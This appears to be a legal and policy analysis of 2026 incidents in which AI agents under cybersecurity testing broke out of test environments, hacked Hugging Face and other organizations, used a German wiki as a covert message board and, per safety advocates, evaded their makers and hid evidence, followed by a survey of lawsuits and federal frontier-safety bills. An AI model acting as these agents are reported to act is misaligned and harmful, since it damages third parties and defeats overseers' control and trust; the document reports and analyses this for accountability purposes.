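A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into accounts on other online services. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that an agent had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations (Fortune, 2026). On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company. An unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model also changed that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a setup error by Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In a letter to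 Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked how Meta contains its models and who approves weaker safeguards during tests (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

More cases came to light in September, several through outsiders. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the same researchers soon traced unauthorized activity on several more sites to agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. Others blamed OpenAI's agents for an attack in May that forced RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to stop accepting new users for a time. OpenAI said it was investigating.

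By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for further cases (Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity*, 2026). The notices covered activity ranging from getting around access controls to "agent spam", junk that agents post on public pages and others have to clean up, so not every notice concerned a break-in (MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*). Some of the sites belonged to governments and universities. OpenAI still ranks the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it has found.

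### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. A victim who loses at least $5,000 can also sue. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), explains that the law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company cannot blame its software as it might blame a disobedient employee. But the act also requires intent, and a court would look for that in OpenAI's staff. If none of them intended the break-in, the company may still have to pay for the damage under other laws, even though it did not violate the act.

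The best argument that OpenAI acted with intent is that it told its agents to hack, though it had asked them to attack practice targets. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the idea that the agents had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue*. Malice isn't the legal test, but his remark would not help a prosecutor.

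Prosecutors can sometimes prove willful blindness instead of knowledge. In 2011 the Supreme Court said this requires that the defendant believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. The June and July alarms show that OpenAI's staff knew agents were attacking the company's own systems. Nothing public shows that they suspected an attack on Hugging Face and avoided finding out. Continuing the exercises may have been reckless, but recklessness about whether a break-in will happen is not enough under the federal act. The act also bars civil suits over negligently designed software, which would give OpenAI another defense if Hugging Face sued.

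California's hacking statute covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's access. That wording is a slightly better fit for a company that launches agents. Since January 1, 2026, a second California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how the first lawsuit over the attack combines the two laws.

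AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't create a new claim. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of an existing claim, and the company can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could accept that its agents' acts count as its own but argue that nobody at the company knew about them. Courts haven't settled whether AB 316 blocks that argument too. If it doesn't, the law will matter much more in negligence cases, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove knowledge, than in cases where the plaintiff does.

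### Negligence, products and contracts

Foreseeability is easier to show here than in the chatbot cases, where families have to argue it from a user's messages. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May and take over an internal service in early July. It can answer that it fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents then found one nobody had known of. But in negligence law the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, not the exact route to it, so OpenAI could not easily claim surprise.

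A plaintiff would also have to show what a careful developer would have done differently. One answer is to use the monitoring that OpenAI runs on its public products, which OpenAI's report concludes would have recognized the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had reason to switch off filters that stop a model from hacking, since it wanted to measure how well the model could hack, but that was not a reason to go without a monitor that only alerts a person.

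Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent a repeat. If the researchers are right, a victim could argue for strict liability, as with blasting, which remains dangerous even when done carefully. However, that rule usually concerns a risk of physical harm, and these agents damaged data.

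A negligence claim could also fail if the loss was purely financial, because courts often refuse to compensate strangers for such losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that its loss was not purely financial because the agents tampered with its systems. But a company that only lost a day's work while Hugging Face repaired its servers would probably recover nothing.

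A company is usually not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, so Meta could argue that Irregular is responsible, and Irregular may have far less money to pay damages. The law makes exceptions for especially dangerous work, and a victim would argue that running a model on hacking exercises with weakened safeguards qualifies.

Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. The strict liability clause in Hawley's AI LEAD Act has the same limit, because it depends on a system's condition when the developer released it. Product law is better suited to an agent that a customer has bought and put to work.

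Contracts may also shift the loss to the business using the agent. Dickinson Wright warns that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's database and does $10 million in damage. The supplier never accepted the provider's terms, so it can still sue the provider. But the provider could argue that the contract makes the retailer bear the loss. A small retailer may be unable to pay, and it knows less than the provider about what the agent can do. These terms do not affect the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

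### The lawsuits and investigations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. It wants a judge to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission and to order the company to change how it tests them. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

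Hugging Face did not join the suit, so LASST must explain how a hack of someone else's servers harmed it. LASST says it had to spend staff time and money responding to the attack, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling supports this argument. It held that an organization can sue under the state's unfair competition law when it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its mission. OpenAI can respond that LASST educates the public about AI dangers anyway. Even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face, because private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under that law.

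Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June over chatbot harms. In late September he asked the court for a temporary injunction and added the break-ins to his argument. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* lists his requests, including a ban on developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" and a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The injunction request belongs to the June case, as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, makes clear, though some accounts call it a new suit.

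The requested order is far broader than anything LASST wants. If a Florida judge granted it in full, one state's court would control what a California company may develop for the whole country. That would be an extreme case of what accelerationists object to in state laws. The attacks cited in the request hit Hugging Face, RubyGems and an Australian government site, among others, so Uthmeier may struggle to show that they endangered Floridians in particular, though his evidence about chatbots and children is more closely connected to the state.

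California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the most serious case, against OpenAI, on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That may be true, but the same problem at other laboratories does not excuse OpenAI.

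Neither of the state's two claims requires proof that anyone intended a hack. The unfair competition claim can rest on misleading statements and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If 80 losses of control counted as one violation each, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, but the total would be much larger if a judge counted every misled customer. The public nuisance claim covers conduct that endangers a community and lets a judge order the defendant to remove the danger. California cities and counties brought the same kind of claim against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

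No ruling on the LASST suit, Florida's request or California's claims is publicly known as of early December 2026.

CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents that included records on safety incidents. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It has not announced charges against either company. If it brought a case under its power over deceptive claims, the case would be about what the companies told the public about their testing, as California's suit is.

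The European Commission plans to investigate both companies, possibly as early as December 2026, and may examine the tests as well. According to The Next Web, by mid-October it had already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which would put these tests outside the Commission's authority. That defense is stronger for OpenAI's research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the company sells a version of Sol.

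### Two proposals for liability

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would rewrite the intent requirement for agents. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage would be liable under the federal hacking law. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

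OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents in the July attack. It could hardly deny knowing that they could hack, because it was testing that ability. A case under the bill would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and prosecutors could use the company's own timeline to argue that point. But the bill could not be used to prosecute the July attack, because the Constitution forbids criminal punishment under a law passed after the act.

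In the retailer example, if neither the retailer nor the developer meant the purchasing agent to break into the supplier's database, today's federal hacking law probably applies to neither. Under the bill, the retailer could be liable if it gave the agent passwords and ignored signs that it was probing other companies' systems. The developer could be liable for selling an agent with known hacking skills without reasonable checks on them.

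Hawley has described the developer's offense as reckless design. The wording that MeriTalk reports is broader, because "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" suggest that carelessness would be enough. That difference may determine how many executives could be prosecuted. Murphy has said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time".

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on October 7, focuses on compensation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the remedy as damages. Present law serves third parties worst. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI's testing team to enforce. A private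 suit for damages would also not depend on an official deciding to act.

The two measures could work together, since one provides for prison sentences and the other for damages to victims. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, calls liability for agents a "stick" and immunity in return for audits and disclosure a "carrot". Both proposals are sticks, and neither is law. Trahan's is still a draft, and the Hawley–Murphy bill will expire on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discusses, is a separate bill about the agents that consumers use.

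### Why populists and safety advocates both want liability for agents

Hawley's case for his bill does not depend on a machine takeover. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that he was tired of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants companies to follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it". Populists would see the Hugging Face attack as a rich company damaging a smaller one and expecting credit for being open about it.

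Safety advocates saw the same event as the failure they had predicted, in which capable systems work together, evade their makers and hide the evidence. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot", and possibly the last, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It is also the kind of small disaster that Weil's proposal for punitive damages requires, because it revealed a larger danger while the company could still pay. Prison also appeals to this camp because it threatens executives even when their company can't pay damages, and insurance can't cover a prison sentence.

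Each side has begun to use the other's arguments. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk'* (2026), a sympathetic account from a right-wing outlet, notes that Uthmeier's request quotes the industry's own warnings about human survival. LASST, a safety group, uses the language of unfair business practices. The allies agree less about what should happen next. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, an idea that safety advocates widely support. Hawley answered "no, no, no" to the companies' requests for an antitrust exemption and a part in writing the rules.

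This issue is difficult for accelerationists because liability for hacking is close to what Sacks recommended in his September post. Many Republicans still put competition with China first.

### The case against criminal penalties

The strongest objection to the Hawley–Murphy bill applies to prison, not to damages. Criminal law normally reserves serious punishment for people who knew they were doing wrong, though there are exceptions. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, though his fine was only $250, and the Clean Water Act allows up to a year in prison for negligent pollution. But a polluter can look up the legal limit for a chemical, while no comparable standard exists for containing an AI agent. If Axios's researchers are right, an executive could follow the best current practice and an agent could still escape.

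That objection weakens if "reasonable safeguards" means what careful companies do. An executive who could not have prevented an escape at reasonable cost would have a defense, while one who restarted the exercises two days after learning that agents had seized an internal system would have a harder time. A jury would still be making up the standard during the case, which is tolerable for financial penalties but much less so for prison sentences.

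The bill could also discourage testing. A developer's knowledge of what its agents can do is part of the offense, so one that never measures their hacking skills can plead ignorance. The phrase "reason to know" is meant to cover such developers, but proving what an executive should have suspected is harder than producing a test report with her name on it. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the tests.

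The other worry is that the next company may publish less, because California's lawyers could draw on OpenAI's own report when they wrote their complaint. METR admits that it weighed the risk that a harsh report might lead developers to stop inviting outsiders in. But OpenAI's openness was limited even without a threat of prison. Bonta accuses it of answering his subpoenas mostly with material it had already published, and outsiders found the activity on the German wiki before OpenAI disclosed it.

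METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and commission independent investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted Congress to require such investigations and compared them to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of plane crashes. The comparison is relevant to liability because federal law keeps the board's findings on the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, so that airlines and manufacturers have less reason to withhold information from investigators. Victims' families can still sue and use the facts that investigators collected.

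## The frontier safety bills before Congress in 2026

The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that federal officials had no clear legal procedure for stopping a dangerous model. A month later, the attack on Hugging Face showed that developers had no federal duty to report a dangerous model that escaped. Five main proposals, four from members of Congress and one from Anthropic, address one or both gaps. None had become law by early December 2026, and a sponsor of the most detailed, a House bill, was rewriting it.

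### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and then spent months looking for a Democrat to back a new attempt. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability. They published a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump's order on voluntary testing. The frontier provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) combined safety plans and outside audits with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. The 269-page draft also covered schools, job data and research.

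The draft met opposition from both parties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On July 23 the draft's six backers, three from each party, introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as a separate bill.

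The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets requirements by developer size. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new release and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. "Large" developers, which include companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would also have to follow a public safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check compliance. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need continuing assessment by a government-licensed outside organization.

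The June draft and the state laws impose their most extensive duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little would be exempt from those duties, but the FRONTIER Act would cover it once its sales passed $50 million. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models.

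Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which closes a gap in California's law. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning of its role. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that attack as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the bill makes incident reports confidential, and the public would get only an anonymized yearly summary, the first due by January 2028.

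The licensed assessors would decide whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the test compares totals, a company can pass while skipping a worthwhile precaution. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $400 million to halve a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If its model has $5 billion a year in benefits, it passes without the precaution, because the expected harm is only $1 billion a year. A court applying negligence law should still call the precaution reasonable.

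The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a month-long breach could cost up to $30 million. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports could also sue for these fines. The bill sets no fine for rejecting an assessor's recommendations, but the Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections mandatory. Members of the public could not sue a developer for breaching the act, and they could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

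### How a federal order to stop a model would work

The FRONTIER Act also adds an emergency power that the June draft lacked. It would let the commerce secretary stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both steps if the danger was too urgent.

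A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and could last 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing the secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. The secretary could then issue a final order with written reasons, for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The company could not ask a federal court in Washington to set the order aside until then, unless it was arguing that the power itself was unconstitutional. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

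Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had more protection than it had in June, because it would have received reasons and could have answered them. But the procedure would not have brought its models back sooner. They returned after 19 days, well before any judge could have reviewed a provisional order.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter sent for that reason would be unenforceable. Officials might still get around the rule by giving another reason, such as the "diversion risks" that Lutnick cited when he lifted the June controls.

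### The other four proposals

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, on the same day as Hawley's product liability bill. The evaluation act would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the tests and could demand a model's code, training data and parameters. No one could release a covered model without taking part, and fines would start at $1 million a day.

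The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no minimum number of deaths for the incidents it covers. These include loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market, which are populist concerns. The bill gives the Energy Department no express power to reject a model that tests badly. The department would instead have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days.

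John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has worked on another bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Its terms are known only from press reports. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the bill most likely to lead to action in 2026 but described a dispute over how far it should go. Cruz wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard to address the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). It is unclear from his phrase whether those judges would be officials or private firms. In 2023 Thune and Klobuchar sponsored a bill that would have had companies certify their own compliance with federal standards for the riskiest systems.

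On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would need no license and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

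Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had released six principles on October 7, without bill text. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. Companies would have to report incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system develops itself or other models without human instruction.

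Cantwell's position has hardened since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill to have NIST's AI center develop voluntary testing standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties under the new framework could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the sponsors would decide on them while drafting a bill.

| Clause | House draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar | Hawley–Blumenthal | Anthropic's draft | Cantwell's framework |
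|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Draft text | Bill text | Press reports only | Bill text | Press reports only | Principles, as reported in the press |
| Firms covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue; fullest duties above $500 million | Above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $5 billion in revenue and from $10 billion in AI spending, over three years | Unclear | Above 10²⁶ operations | Unclear | Frontier developers; no threshold reported |
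| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Same, from a single incident; adds help with cyber weapons | Unclear | No minimum; includes loss of control and harm to jobs or competition | "Imminent catastrophic risk" for blocking; definition unclear | Includes loss of control and agents escaping tests |
| Who tests | Licensed private organizations | Private auditors; licensed assessors for the largest firms | "Independent judges" (Cruz) | Energy Department | Unlicensed outside evaluators | Government and third parties |
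| Blocking a release | No emergency order | Commerce Department order, with court review later | Unclear | No release without taking part in testing | Court order only | Unclear |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day per violation | Same; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | Unclear | At least $1 million a day | Unclear | Undecided; civil or criminal |
| Right to sue | Whistleblowers; victims of an assessor's willful misconduct | Victims of an assessor's willful misconduct | Unclear | None | Unclear | Unclear |
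| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Unclear; Cruz wants to end the patchwork | None | Some; wording under revision | Unclear |

### Government or private evaluators

A government tester does not depend on the company for payment and can use classified information. Cantwell's aide suggested dividing the work by subject. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon may need national security experts, while outside groups may be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

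Private evaluators can hire faster and pay more, but someone has to fund them. Under the Illinois law, the company pays and the state cannot write rules, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Anthropic's draft carries the same risk because its evaluators would not need a license.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and the company had ignored it. The bill has to rely mainly on this threat because it bars nearly all lawsuits against assessors.

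The licensing system would also start slowly, although the emergency power would be available at once. The department would have 180 days to write the rules, and no company would need an assessor until a year after the department first licensed one that had room for clients. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the first assessments would probably not begin before the end of 2028.

Government testing does not guarantee a good decision. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's researchers rated its safeguards highly in June, yet the department's leaders still forced the models off the market. If that account is right, the problem was that officials could overrule their experts without giving reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, but the commerce secretary would still make the final decision. The secretary would have to consult the department's new head of AI security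 but would not have to agree with her.

### An agency order or a court order

American law already uses both agency orders and court action. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own order in March 2019, while the Food and Drug Administration must go to court before seizing a dangerous drug.

Requiring a court order, as Anthropic proposes, would protect a company from a political grudge or a faulty test. After June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, but so does any company that might fall out with an administration. Courts can also act quickly in an emergency, when a federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side. But the judge would have to weigh technical and perhaps classified evidence within hours. If officials failed to persuade the judge, the model would stay available while they appealed.

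The House bill puts more of the risk on the company. A secretary who misjudged the evidence could keep a model off the market for 45 days before a court could review the decision. A company earning $20 million a day from the model would lose $900 million. Congress could reduce this cost by letting the order take effect at once and giving the company a hearing before a judge within a week. The FRONTIER Act rules that out, even though the hearing would not delay the order.

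### Catastrophe alone, or liability and child safety too

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors left out provisions on children, workers and compensation for victims to get a bill passed. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed one that could become law. Trahan has put her liability proposals in a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, and Hawley has also kept his liability bills separate from his testing bill. Cantwell's framework covers children's use of AI, worker training and the use of AI in important decisions about people, though her aide said it might be split into more than one bill.

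Supporters of a broad bill worry about losing their bargaining power. The industry wants preemption from Congress more than anything else. If companies get it in exchange for safety reports that they mostly publish already, they will have less reason to accept liability for chatbot deaths or hacked servers later. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, said in June that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the states had done far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection.

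The House bill creates no new liability for developers, but it may limit existing liability. The June draft expressly preserved every remedy under state common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence. The FRONTIER Act instead protects "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers, a category that probably includes negligence. But the House bill also bars states from imposing any "other requirement" on developers about audits or disclosure, and the Supreme Court's 2008 decision on medical devices treated common-law duties as state "requirements". A company sued for failing to hire an outside evaluator could use that decision in its defense. Restoring the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies would remove most of the doubt.

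### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

Regulatory capture happens when firms gain an advantage by bending a law that is meant to restrain them. Accelerationists accuse mainly Anthropic of this. In October 2025 Sacks said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was damaging start-ups.

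Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that California's law, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties. His point also holds for the House bill, which, like the state laws, spares start-ups that build on another company's model. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said it covered only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

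The charge is more plausible for firms trying to join that handful. A developer with $50 million in revenue over three years averages about $17 million a year. A yearly audit costing a hypothetical $5 million would take about 30 percent of that, but only a tiny share of the revenue of a company earning billions. However, the same developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over those three years, and three audits would add at most 1.5 percent to that. Investors who can pay for the computing power can probably pay for the audits.

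Anthropic's leaked draft points to a different kind of capture, in which a company seeks lenient rules for itself. The bill, which Anthropic wrote in private, would have let the company choose unlicensed evaluators and required the government to go to court to stop its models. Companies often send draft language to Congress, and legislators are free to reject it. But safety advocates could object to these terms only because someone leaked them, and Anthropic agreed to revise the wording only after they objected.

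At the Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley rejected both the AI companies' wish to help write the rules and their requests for an exemption from antitrust law. The companies want the exemption because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, so a pact among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like a cartel. Altman and Amodei talk about pacing frontier development together because if one company slowed down alone, the others would overtake it.

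Hawley has good reason to be suspicious, because an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a joint slowdown could also let the largest companies delay a cheaper product or agree on terms that shut out a new rival. Congress has granted narrower exemptions, such as a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, which the June House draft would have extended through fiscal year 2035. A similar exemption for sharing test results and warnings would meet much of the safety need without letting companies decide together when to release products. If Congress set the conditions for release, companies would have little need to agree on a pace.

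### The best federal draft, and why Bullock opposed it

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He mainly praised it for letting the Commerce Department write detailed rules. California cannot make xAI improve a vague safety framework that meets the letter of the law, but federal rules could set a minimum quality for such frameworks. He also thinks the federal government needs to start building expertise now, because doing so could take years and only the federal government can handle the most serious national security risks.

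He did see weaknesses in the federal provisions. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, though a company might create a serious danger without breaking federal law. It was also unclear what would happen to a company whose auditor found its precautions inadequate. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power partly fixes the second weakness, but the bill drops whistleblower protection.

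Bullock objected mainly to preemption. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing federal statute uses that phrase, so he looked at how courts had read similar ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which was a matter for federal law alone. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law on chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

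Bullock thought the draft would probably override several existing state laws, including a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material and the law that replaced Colorado's original AI act. He thought it might also override child-safety rules for chatbots. An explanatory document from Trahan's office, which Roll Call described, listed California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking AI content among those the draft would override. Bullock worried even more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI grows more capable. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

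Bullock reads the case law carefully, though he admits that nobody can be sure how courts would interpret the new phrase. The claim that the draft would be harmful overall depends on a forecast that states would keep passing stronger laws while Congress left a weak one in place. The record since 2024 supports this forecast. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which federal duties replace only the state duties on the same subject.

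The FRONTIER Act, introduced after Bullock gave his assessment, comes much closer to that. It limits preemption to disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. They could probably also make developers pay for a catastrophe, or forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as long as they did not require advance approval. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as matching preemption to the functions the act itself performs.

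The federal duties apply only to companies above certain thresholds, but the preemption clause protects every AI developer, so a state could not demand a catastrophic-risk audit from a company too small for the federal one. The recurring evaluations in the Massachusetts proposal would be void. The clause bars "new substantive obligations", and because the bill does not define "new", lawyers could argue over whether California's existing law survives. The three-year limit is also gone. At a conference on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticized a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to a bill with no end date.

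Industry groups want a broad federal override of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preempting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it cannot justify a bill that displaces only a few frontier safety laws.

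### Trahan's rewrite and the prospects for 2027

On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The bill would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on and that she might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

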